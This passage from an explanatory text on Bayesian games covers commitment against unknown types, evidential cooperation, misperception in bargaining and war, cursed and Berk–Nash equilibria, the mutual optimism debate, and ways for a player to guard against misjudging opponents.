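0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.4 × x = 0.6 − 0.2x.

This loss falls as x rises, reaching 0.45 at x = 3/4. Above 3/4, the northern thief switches to South, where the guard seldom is, and the loss jumps to more than 0.75. So the owner should set x at 3/4, or just below it to make sure the northern thief still chooses North.

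If the owner knew the thief's type, the loss would be only 0.25, because the guard could spend three nights in four at that thief's preferred warehouse. But if the thief could be either type, a rule designed for the northern thief would leave South unguarded against the southern thief three nights in four.

Commitment still helps the owner. Without it, the guard would still be at North with probability 3/4 in the only equilibrium, but the northern thief would go to South one time in six, and the loss would be 0.5. If this thief always chose North, the owner would want the guard there every night, and the thief would expect that. A visible commitment removes this problem because the thief knows that the owner won't change the rule.

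The owner's problem was easy because only two values of x mattered. In general, the leader has to consider how each type would respond to each possible commitment. With 20 types and two actions each, there are over a million combinations of responses. If the leader also has just two actions, at most 21 of these combinations can occur, because each type changes its response at most once as x rises from 0 to 1. The leader can find the best commitment for each of these combinations and then compare those commitments.

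The number of combinations that can occur grows quickly as the leader's number of actions increases. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 result by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that finding the best commitment is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method is fast for all large cases, and most computer scientists think none exists. This applies to the worst cases, so a leader with few actions can still solve the problem quickly.

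### Learning about the types

A leader who faces many followers in turn can learn from what they do. Researchers measure the loss from having to learn as *regret*, which is how much less the leader earns over T rounds than it would have by using the best commitment from the start.

Personnat and colleagues assumed that the leader knows the payoffs of every possible type but not how common each type is. In the guard example, the owner would know what both kinds of thief want, but not that 60% of thieves are northern. Their algorithms keep regret to roughly the square root of T, the number of rounds, apart from factors that depend on the size of the game. If regret is 10 after 100 rounds, it is about 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This holds even if the leader sees only the followers' actions, not their types, because the leader can work out what each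 type would have done.

Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, studied a leader who doesn't know the types' payoffs either. They pointed out that a defender can hardly know what every possible attacker wants. Their results depend on what the leader sees after each round:

| What the leader knows at the start | Regret if it sees only actions | Regret if it also sees types |
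|---|---|---|
| The types' payoffs, but not how common they are | About √T | About √T |
| Neither | In the worst case, at least about 2²ᴸ over a similar number of rounds | About √T |

L is the number of bits needed to write down one of the follower's payoffs. For 32-bit payoffs, 2²ᴸ is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Playing that many rounds at a million per second would take the leader more than half a million years.

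To prove this, Bollini and colleagues constructed a huge family of games. In each one, the leader earns something only if its commitment falls in a tiny region where every type responds with the one action that benefits the leader. Outside that region, the responses are the same in every game, so when the leader fails, it learns only that the region is not where it tried. In the worst case, it has to search almost everywhere. These games need only a few types and actions, but they are designed to be difficult, and a leader might learn much faster in a typical game.

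Seeing the types makes learning practical because the leader can then study each type separately. If the warehouse owner knew which thieves were northern, the owner could find the value of x at which those thieves change targets by halving the range with each observation. Ten observations would locate it to within 0.001. In each stage, Bollini and colleagues' algorithm estimates how common the types are, learns how the more common ones respond, and drops commitments that are clearly too poor. It then repeats these steps with half the margin of error. The number of rounds needed still grows exponentially with the number of the leader's actions, which earlier work had shown to be unavoidable even with a single type of follower.

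Both studies assume that followers consider only the current round. A follower who expected to meet the leader again might imitate another type to get a better commitment later, much as a weak monopolist fights to seem strong.

### Influence without contact

All these methods require the other player to observe a demand, a menu or a rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers players who can never observe or affect each other. The idea is that the universe is probably so large that it contains distant civilisations whose members reason much as humans do. If one person decides to help others with different values, that is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere will do the same, just as a computer program's choice is strong evidence of what an identical copy will choose. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news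 about what will happen, so under this theory the person should take this evidence into account.

Treutlein models this as a Bayesian game with a very large number of players. A player's type consists of its values and its circumstances. Each player cares about what happens everywhere and can spend its resources on its own values or on those of other types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player spends only on its own values because it takes the others' choices as given. Treutlein therefore uses a *dependency equilibrium*, in which a player's choice can be evidence about what others choose.

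Suppose there are two types, and each player believes that any other player shares its values with probability p. Everyone spends a fraction s of their resources on the other type's values, and the benefit is the square root of the amount spent. A player then expects from each other player

p × √(1 − s) + (1 − p) × √s.

The first term is what players of the player's own type do for their shared values, and the second is what the other type does for those values. Without cooperation, s is 0 and the player expects a payoff of p. The best s gives an expected payoff of √(p² + (1 − p)²). At p = 1/2, each player spends half its resources on the other type's values and expects 41% more than without cooperation.

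The gains shrink quickly as players become less confident that the other type exists. The table also shows a second version of the model, in which each player has a billion units of resources and the benefit is the logarithm of the amount spent.

| Belief in the other type | Gain with square-root benefits | Gain with logarithmic benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
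| 1% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square-root benefits, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the belief. At a belief of 10%, help from the other type is less likely to arrive, and each player also gives less because most of the others probably share its values. The best s is then only 1.2%. With logarithmic benefits, cooperation stays worthwhile at lower beliefs, because the first small part of a player's resources helps the other type a lot and the player loses very little by giving it up.

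Doubting that others reason the same way has the same effect as doubting that they exist. If a player thinks there is a 25% chance that another player has the other values, and that only 40% of players with those values would reason as it does, it can expect only 10% of the other players to return its help.

The model assumes that one's own choice is evidence about the choices of distant strangers, and that this is a reason to act, so it doesn't show that anyone should cooperate in this way. Treutlein also assumes a common prior, and warns that the analysis might fail completely without one. Players who can't communicate would have to settle on the same compromise independently. Even then, some might do better by cooperating only with one another and leaving out a type that has little to offer in return.

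## What happens when a player's type is misjudged?

A player who chooses a demand, a menu or a commitment for an opponent of unknown type needs to know how common each type is, and its estimates may be wrong. It may also fail to consider the true type, or know the types well but miss what an opponent's action implies. Some of these mistakes do almost no harm, but others lead to wars or persist however much evidence the player sees.

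### Asking for too much or too little

In the territorial dispute, A demanded 0.65 because it thought B's cost of fighting was spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. Suppose the costs really run only to 0.2. B refuses if its cost is below 0.15, so the chance of war is 75%, and A gets

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.4625.

With correct beliefs, A would have demanded 0.55 and had an expected payoff of 0.5125. Even the safe demand of 0.5, which every type accepts, would have been better than demanding 0.65. If A makes the opposite mistake and thinks the costs go up to 0.2 when they go up to 0.4, it demands 0.55 when it should demand 0.65. The table gives A's expected payoff, with the chance of war in brackets.

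| A's demand | B's costs run to 0.2 | B's costs run to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 (0%) | 0.500 (0%) |
| 0.55 | 0.513 (25%) | 0.531 (12.5%) |
| 0.65 | 0.463 (75%) | 0.556 (37.5%) |

A loses 0.05 when it overestimates B's costs and acts too boldly, and 0.025 when it underestimates them and acts too cautiously. The difference is larger for B, which also loses 0.05 on average when A is too bold, because there are more wars, but gains 0.075 from better terms and fewer wars when A is too cautious.

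Small errors matter much less. If A thought the costs ran as high as 0.22 instead of 0.2, it would demand 0.56 and lose only 0.0005. An error one-tenth as large causes one-hundredth of the loss, because near the best demand the gain from asking for slightly more almost balances the extra risk of war.

Political scientists have found both mistakes in real wars. Robert Jervis's *War and Misperception* contrasts two patterns. In one, modelled on the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates how willing other states are to fight. In the other, modelled on the First, states exaggerate one another's hostility and rely on threats when they could have settled their differences. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare calls these the deterrence model and the spiral model. Opposite misperceptions lead states in the two models to expect that their policies will make the other side comply.

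A's demand of 0.65 is a failure of deterrence, since A would have demanded less if it had known that B was ready to fight. If A overestimates B's readiness to fight, it also demands less, so the mistake does not cause a spiral in this game. A similar mistake can cause one in the arms race, where a frightened country arms. With the payoffs used earlier (μ = 0.05 and d = 1.2), a country whose cost of arming is 0.5 would arm if it thought its rival was more than 39% likely to arm. A peaceful rival that saw this would have a reason to arm too.

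The two mistakes also differ in how easily a state discovers them. Another MIT OpenCourseWare note describes a state that bullies its neighbours because it thinks they are cowards. The state knows it is provoking them, so it learns from their resistance that they are not. But a state that arms out of fear may see its rival's response as proof that the fear was justified. In the territorial dispute, if A always makes the safe demand, it never finds out how much more it could have had.

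A state can also misjudge what its opponent values, and a threat fails if the opponent would welcome the punishment. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* illustrates this with the folk tale of Br'er Rabbit, who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he is at home. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) adds misjudgements of third states, such as a rival's possible allies, and lists several ways misperception can lead to war, including overconfidence, failed appeasement and pre-emptive strikes.

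Leaders in this history who went to war had often misjudged each other, but these cases are not enough to establish how often misjudgement leads to war. Scholars study wars more than peace, so they know little about how accurate leaders' perceptions are when no war follows.

### When the other side knows about the mistake

In the territorial dispute, B only responded to A's demand. A player who knows that an opponent holds a false belief can also change its own plan to take advantage of it. Harsanyi showed in 1968 that his theory also applies to this problem.

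A simple card game illustrates the effect of misjudging a player's type. Two players each put £1 on the table. Player 1 draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and looks at it in secret. Player 1 then either folds and loses the £1 or raises by adding another £1. If player 1 raises, player 2 can fold or match the raise. If player 2 matches, player 1 wins all the money with a high card and loses it with a low one.

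In equilibrium, player 1 always raises with a high card and raises a third of the time with a low card, and player 2 matches two-thirds of raises. A raise then comes from a high card with probability 3/4, and player 2 loses £1 on average whether it folds or matches. With a low card, player 1 also loses £1 on average whether it folds or raises. Overall, player 1 wins about 33p per game.

Now suppose player 2 wrongly believes that 80% of the cards are high. Even if player 1 raised with every card, player 2 would think a raise had an 80% chance of coming from a high card. This is above 3/4, so player 2 folds. If player 1 knows about the mistake, it can raise every time and win £1 per game, three times as much as before.

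If player 1 doesn't know about the mistake and keeps to the equilibrium plan, player 2 is no worse off folding, because folding and matching are equally good against that plan. The mistake hurts player 2 only if player 1 exploits it.

The players' beliefs about the cards fit no common prior here, so the analyst has to work out player 2's plan from that player's false beliefs and then find player 1's best response using the true odds. Harsanyi noted that Selten's version of a Bayesian game, which treats every type as a separate player, can also represent beliefs that fit no common prior.

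Exploiting a mistake is risky because player 2 may have learned the true odds, in which case it can match every raise. If player 1 still raised every time, it would only break even instead of earning the 33p that the equilibrium plan guarantees.

A player may also try to mislead others about its type. In Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness*, a strong state gets better terms in bargaining if its opponent thinks it is strong, but if they fight, it can surprise an opponent that thinks it is weak. The state may therefore pretend to be weak during the crisis, so its opponent cannot safely assume that a state sending no signal of strength is weak.

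Sometimes a distorted belief helps the player who holds it. Suppose firm A in the plant game is convinced, whatever anyone tells it, that B will stay out. A will build, and if B knows this, B's best response is to stay out, so A earns 3. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2019) studies when such distortions can last. In its equilibrium, each player responds as well as it can to its distorted belief, and neither would do better with a different distortion. A's stubbornness works only if B is flexible and knows about it. If both firms were equally stubborn, both would build and lose 1.

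### A type that is not on the list

Updating by Bayes' rule corrects a player's wrong probabilities if the evidence is good enough, but it can't bring back a type that the player has ruled out. The rule multiplies the prior, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

After repeated evidence, even a tiny positive prior leads to very different beliefs than a prior of zero. In the price-cut example, a low-cost firm was eight times as likely to cut its prices as a high-cost one. Assume that each type's decisions are independent from year to year. If a rival initially gives low costs a probability of one in a million and then sees price cuts in seven separate years, that probability rises to about 68%, whereas it would remain zero for a rival who started at zero.

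In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which players who meet repeatedly learn to predict each other. Each player's beliefs must give positive probability to any set of game histories that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies. A player can meet this condition by giving the opponent's true strategy some probability, however small. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' predictions then become almost correct, and that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players may never learn each other's payoffs, or what the other would have done in situations that never arose.

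This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. In 1997 John Nachbar showed that if players consider a wide range of simple strategies for their opponents, their own best responses may fall outside the range their opponents consider.

When the list of types leaves out the true one, a Bayesian learner comes to favour whichever listed type best fits the evidence. The statistician Robert Berk proved a result of this kind in 1966. But in a game, the evidence depends on the players' actions, which depend on their beliefs. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo included this dependence in their *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016. Each player's strategy must be the best one given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs must give probability only to the models that, among those the player considers, best fit the evidence the players' strategies produce.

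Suppose A deals with B many times, and each time makes a modest demand, which is worth 1 if B accepts, or a large one, which is worth 2. A refusal is worth 0. A thinks that B is either soft or hard, but B is really a third type, which cares less about the size of the demand than A imagines:

| | Accepts a modest demand | Accepts a large demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft type** | 90% | 70% |
| **Hard type** | 60% | 20% |
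| **Actual B** | 70% | 60% |

If B is soft, A should make large demands, which would earn A 1.4 on average, compared with 0.9 for modest demands. If B is hard, A should make modest demands, which would earn 0.6, compared with 0.4 for large ones. If A initially thinks there is a 20% chance that B is soft, modest demands look better.

B accepts about 70 of the first 100. Esponda and Pouzo measure how badly a model fits by

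Σ (true probability) × ln(true probability / predicted probability),

where the sum covers the possible outcomes, here acceptance and refusal. For modest demands this is 0.02 for the hard type and 0.15 for the soft type, so the hard type fits better. After 100 demands, A thinks the odds against a soft B are about two million to one. It keeps making modest demands and earns 0.7 each time, though large ones would earn 1.2.

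If A had started with large demands, B would have accepted 60% of them. That rate fits the soft type much better than the hard one, so A would have kept making them. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria in which A is almost certain of something false, and A's initial beliefs determine which one it reaches.

Learning may also never settle. If B really accepted 85% of modest demands and 30% of large ones, modest demands would persuade A that B was soft, so A would switch to large ones. The responses to those would persuade A that B was hard, and A would switch back. Esponda and Pouzo show that if such learners' behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

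A could notice the problem by checking whether any listed type fits B's behavior well. After 1,000 modest demands, B would have accepted about 700, while a hard type would accept 600 on average and almost never as many as 700. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another, so A would need to make this check separately.

### Missing what an action implies

A player can correctly identify an opponent's possible types and their probabilities and still lose by overlooking that the opponent's action depends on its type. The standard example is a takeover. A company is worth v to its owner, who knows v. The bidder knows only that v is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, and that the company would be worth 1.5v under the bidder's management. The bidder makes one offer, and the owner accepts it if it is at least v.

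It is tempting to reason that the company is worth 50 to its owner on average, and therefore 75 to the bidder, so that a bid of 60 should bring a profit. But the owner accepts 60 only if v is 60 or less. The companies that the bidder can buy at that price are worth 30 to their owners on average, and 45 to the bidder, who therefore loses 15. For any bid b up to 100, the average company that the bidder gets is worth

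1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b,

so every successful bid loses a quarter of its value on average. The bidder should offer nothing, even though the company is always worth more to the bidder than to the owner.

William Samuelson and Max Bazerman reported in 1985 that most people who tried this problem bid between 50 and 75. A later experiment gave MBA students 20 rounds with feedback after each, and only about 7% of them learned to stop bidding. The feedback is confusing because, when the owner accepts a bid of 60, the bidder still makes a profit one time in three.

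Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed *cursed equilibrium* in 2005 to describe players who correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on the others' types. A cursed player acts as if, with probability χ, the others' actions had nothing to do with their types. At χ = 0, the result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and at χ = 1 the player ignores the connection completely.

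In the takeover problem, a cursed bidder thinks that a company it can buy for b is worth

(1 − χ) × 0.75b + χ × 75

on average. It also knows that the owner accepts with probability b/100. Its best bid is 150χ/(1 + 3χ), which is 30 if χ is 0.5 and 37.5 if χ is 1.

Cursedness matters only if another player's type directly affects one's own payoff. It doesn't affect the firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market, because the firm cares only whether the monopolist fights. It does affect the people who could swap slips of paper, since a fully cursed person with £300 would agree to swap, expecting a slip of average value. In elections, cursed voters would read too little into a candidate's silence about policy, so both moderate and extreme candidates could hide their views.

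Eyster and Rabin compared their theory with data from experiments on auctions, trade and voting, and found that some degree of cursedness fitted a broad range of the data better than Bayesian Nash equilibrium did. But the theory does not fully explain the takeover results, because even a completely cursed bidder would offer 37.5, well below the usual offers of 50 to 75.

There is also evidence that people make the same mistake when no other player is involved. In 2009 Gary Charness and Dan Levin turned the takeover problem into a decision for one person, with no owner, and people still overbid. They concluded that people struggle to reason about what will be true if some future event happens. Cursed equilibrium may therefore describe the behaviour in many games without explaining its cause.

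### Can two optimists go to war?

When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated, according to *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020). The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin this way, with each side expecting to gain more from fighting than the other will concede. Game theorists disagree about whether rational states could go to war for this reason.

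*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that two rational countries could not go to war just because each expects to win. It begins with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small cost. If Alice considers only her own die, she will play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons in the same way, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a 4. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse. Once both refuse with a 4, the same argument rules out playing with a 5. With a 6, each would expect a tie and still have to pay the cost, so neither ever plays.

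Their theorem extends this to war under four main assumptions:

- Both states start from a common prior.
- War costs more than a settlement.
- War is a public event, so both sides know when it is about to happen.
- Either side can avoid war by choosing to negotiate, and the settlement does not depend on who chose to.

If war broke out in some set of situations, each state would have to expect at least as much from war as from a settlement, averaged over that set. But the two states' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares in a settlement, so after subtracting the costs of war, their expectations cannot both be right. For the same reason, people with a common prior do not make bets that they both know to be favourable.

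Fey and Ramsay proved that the theorem still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as when leaders ignore bad news or fail to see what the absence of news implies. It can fail if a leader rules out the true situation, which is the error of omitting the true type, or if the states start from different priors.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the ordinary bargaining model already shows how mutual optimism causes war. A satisfied state, S, makes an offer to a dissatisfied one, D, which may be strong or weak. Suppose a strong D wins a war with probability 3/4 and a weak one with probability 1/4, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong D accepts any share of at least 0.65, and a weak D any share of at least 0.15. S does better offering 0.15 if it thinks the probability that D is strong is below about 0.71. Slantchev and Tarar call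 S optimistic if it believes this, and call D optimistic if it is strong. War happens exactly when both are optimistic, because S then offers 0.15 and a strong D rejects it.

Fey and Ramsay do not count this as mutual optimism. When D refuses, S learns that D is strong and would now prefer to offer 0.65, but the rules of the game do not allow this. If the two sides had a "hot line", S would call D and settle.

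Slantchev and Tarar answer that S may stay optimistic after a refusal if there are more than two types. If there is also a moderate D that wins half the time, and all three types are equally likely, S first offers 0.15. A refusal raises the probability that D is strong from 1/3 to 1/2, which is still low enough for S to offer only 0.4 next. A strong D would refuse that too.

They also question the hot line. If S could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything, and D would have to accept terms worse for it than fighting. The same problem affects Fey and Ramsay's model. Suppose war is worth 0.25 to each side, and the settlement gives S 0.8 and D 0.2. D would rather fight, but S can choose to negotiate, which gives D 0.2. War is impossible here even when both sides know everything, so information cannot be the reason for the peace.

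This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a general account of war, but Fey and Ramsay say they did not intend it as one and chose their assumptions to separate mutual optimism from other causes. Much of the disagreement is about what "mutual optimism" means. Fey and Ramsay's definition requires both sides to prefer war at the last moment, while Slantchev and Tarar look at what S believes when it makes its offer. In Slantchev and Tarar's main model, only D has private information.

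Both results hold for players who draw the right conclusions from each other's behaviour. If Alice and Bob were fully cursed, neither would consider what the other's agreement implied, so each would play with a 4, 5 or 6. They would play in a quarter of cases, each expecting to gain, although their combined payoff would always be negative.

### What can a player do to protect itself?

A player who doubts its own beliefs can choose an action that does fairly well under all the possibilities it takes seriously. In the territorial dispute, a demand of 0.5 gives A 0.5 whether B's costs go up to 0.2 or 0.4. A demand of 0.55 gives a higher average payoff in both cases. That average is at least 0.5125, the highest minimum any demand offers. But a demand of 0.55 carries some risk of war, and if the costs go up to 0.4, it averages 0.025 less than the best demand for that case. A player who cares more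 about avoiding war than these payoffs suggest would still choose 0.5.

But a demand is safe only if the rest of the model is right. If A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 instead of 0.5, B will refuse even the demand of 0.5 when B's cost is below 0.1. When costs range up to 0.4, that happens a quarter of the time.

Another protection is to test the other player before risking much. In the example of the modest and large demands, A could make 40 large demands as a test. By A's own estimate, each one would lower its payoff by 0.2, or 8 in total. B would accept about 24 of them, where A expected 8. This would raise A's probability that B is soft to about 45%, despite earlier odds of two million to one against it. A would then switch to large demands for good, which is the better action even though A would still be wrong about B's type.

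Tests are less useful when the other player has a reason to pass them. A dishonest borrower who could gain 10 by defaulting on a small loan now, or 100 by defaulting on a larger one later, will repay the small loan. The lender learns something only if the first loan is large enough to tempt a dishonest borrower to default, which makes the test more expensive.

In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can limit its losses without knowing the opponent's beliefs. In the card game, if player 2 matches two raises in three, it loses at most 33p per game on average, whatever player 1 does. But with this strategy, player 2 does no better when player 1 raises too often or too seldom with low cards. Player 2 could instead break even by matching every raise if player 1 raised with every card, or by always folding if player 1 never raised with a low card.

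Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that a player in any game can potentially do better by exploiting an opponent's weaknesses than by following a fixed equilibrium strategy. They also argue that Nash equilibrium has no compelling justification outside two-player games in which the players' interests are completely opposed. In the plant game, for example, a firm that follows the equilibrium in which it builds will lose 1 if its rival follows the other equilibrium.

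When players meet many times, a player can use a *no-regret* learning rule, which assumes nothing about the opponent's type. The rule guarantees that, over many rounds, the player's average payoff will be almost as high as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. A player following such a rule could not keep making modest demands forever. After 1,000 rounds of modest demands, the player would have earned about 700, compared with 1,200 from large demands, and the guarantee rules out a gap that keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

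However, the guarantee takes the opponent's actions as given, and a clever opponent will adapt to the rule. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) cite a result that an auctioneer can take all of a bidder's potential gain if the bidder uses certain no-regret rules. They therefore study a learner who knows the possible types of opponent and their probabilities, and commits to a learning rule that the opponent can see. Each type then plays the sequence of actions that is best for it.

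They treat a rule as a menu of the long-run outcomes an opponent could bring about. As in the screening examples, each type picks the outcome it likes best, so the learner's problem is to design the menu. They found an efficient way to design it when the rule must also be no-regret. In effect, the rule offers each type an outcome, and if the opponent departs from it, the learner switches to a stricter rule. The stricter rule ensures that the learner would not have gained by replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it played that action.

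Without the no-regret requirement, the learner may be able to earn more, but the best rule is harder to find. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give methods that are efficient if either the game or the number of types is small. They also give an efficient rule for a learner who wants the highest payoff it can guarantee against the worst type on the list. Under this rule, the learner starts with optimistic assumptions about which menus are achievable and makes them more cautious whenever play shows they were wrong.

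All these rules are designed for a known list of types, but the opponent's type may not be on that list. A rule that is also no-regret keeps its basic guarantee even then, because that guarantee holds against any sequence of actions, but a rule chosen only for its payoff against the listed types has no such guarantee.
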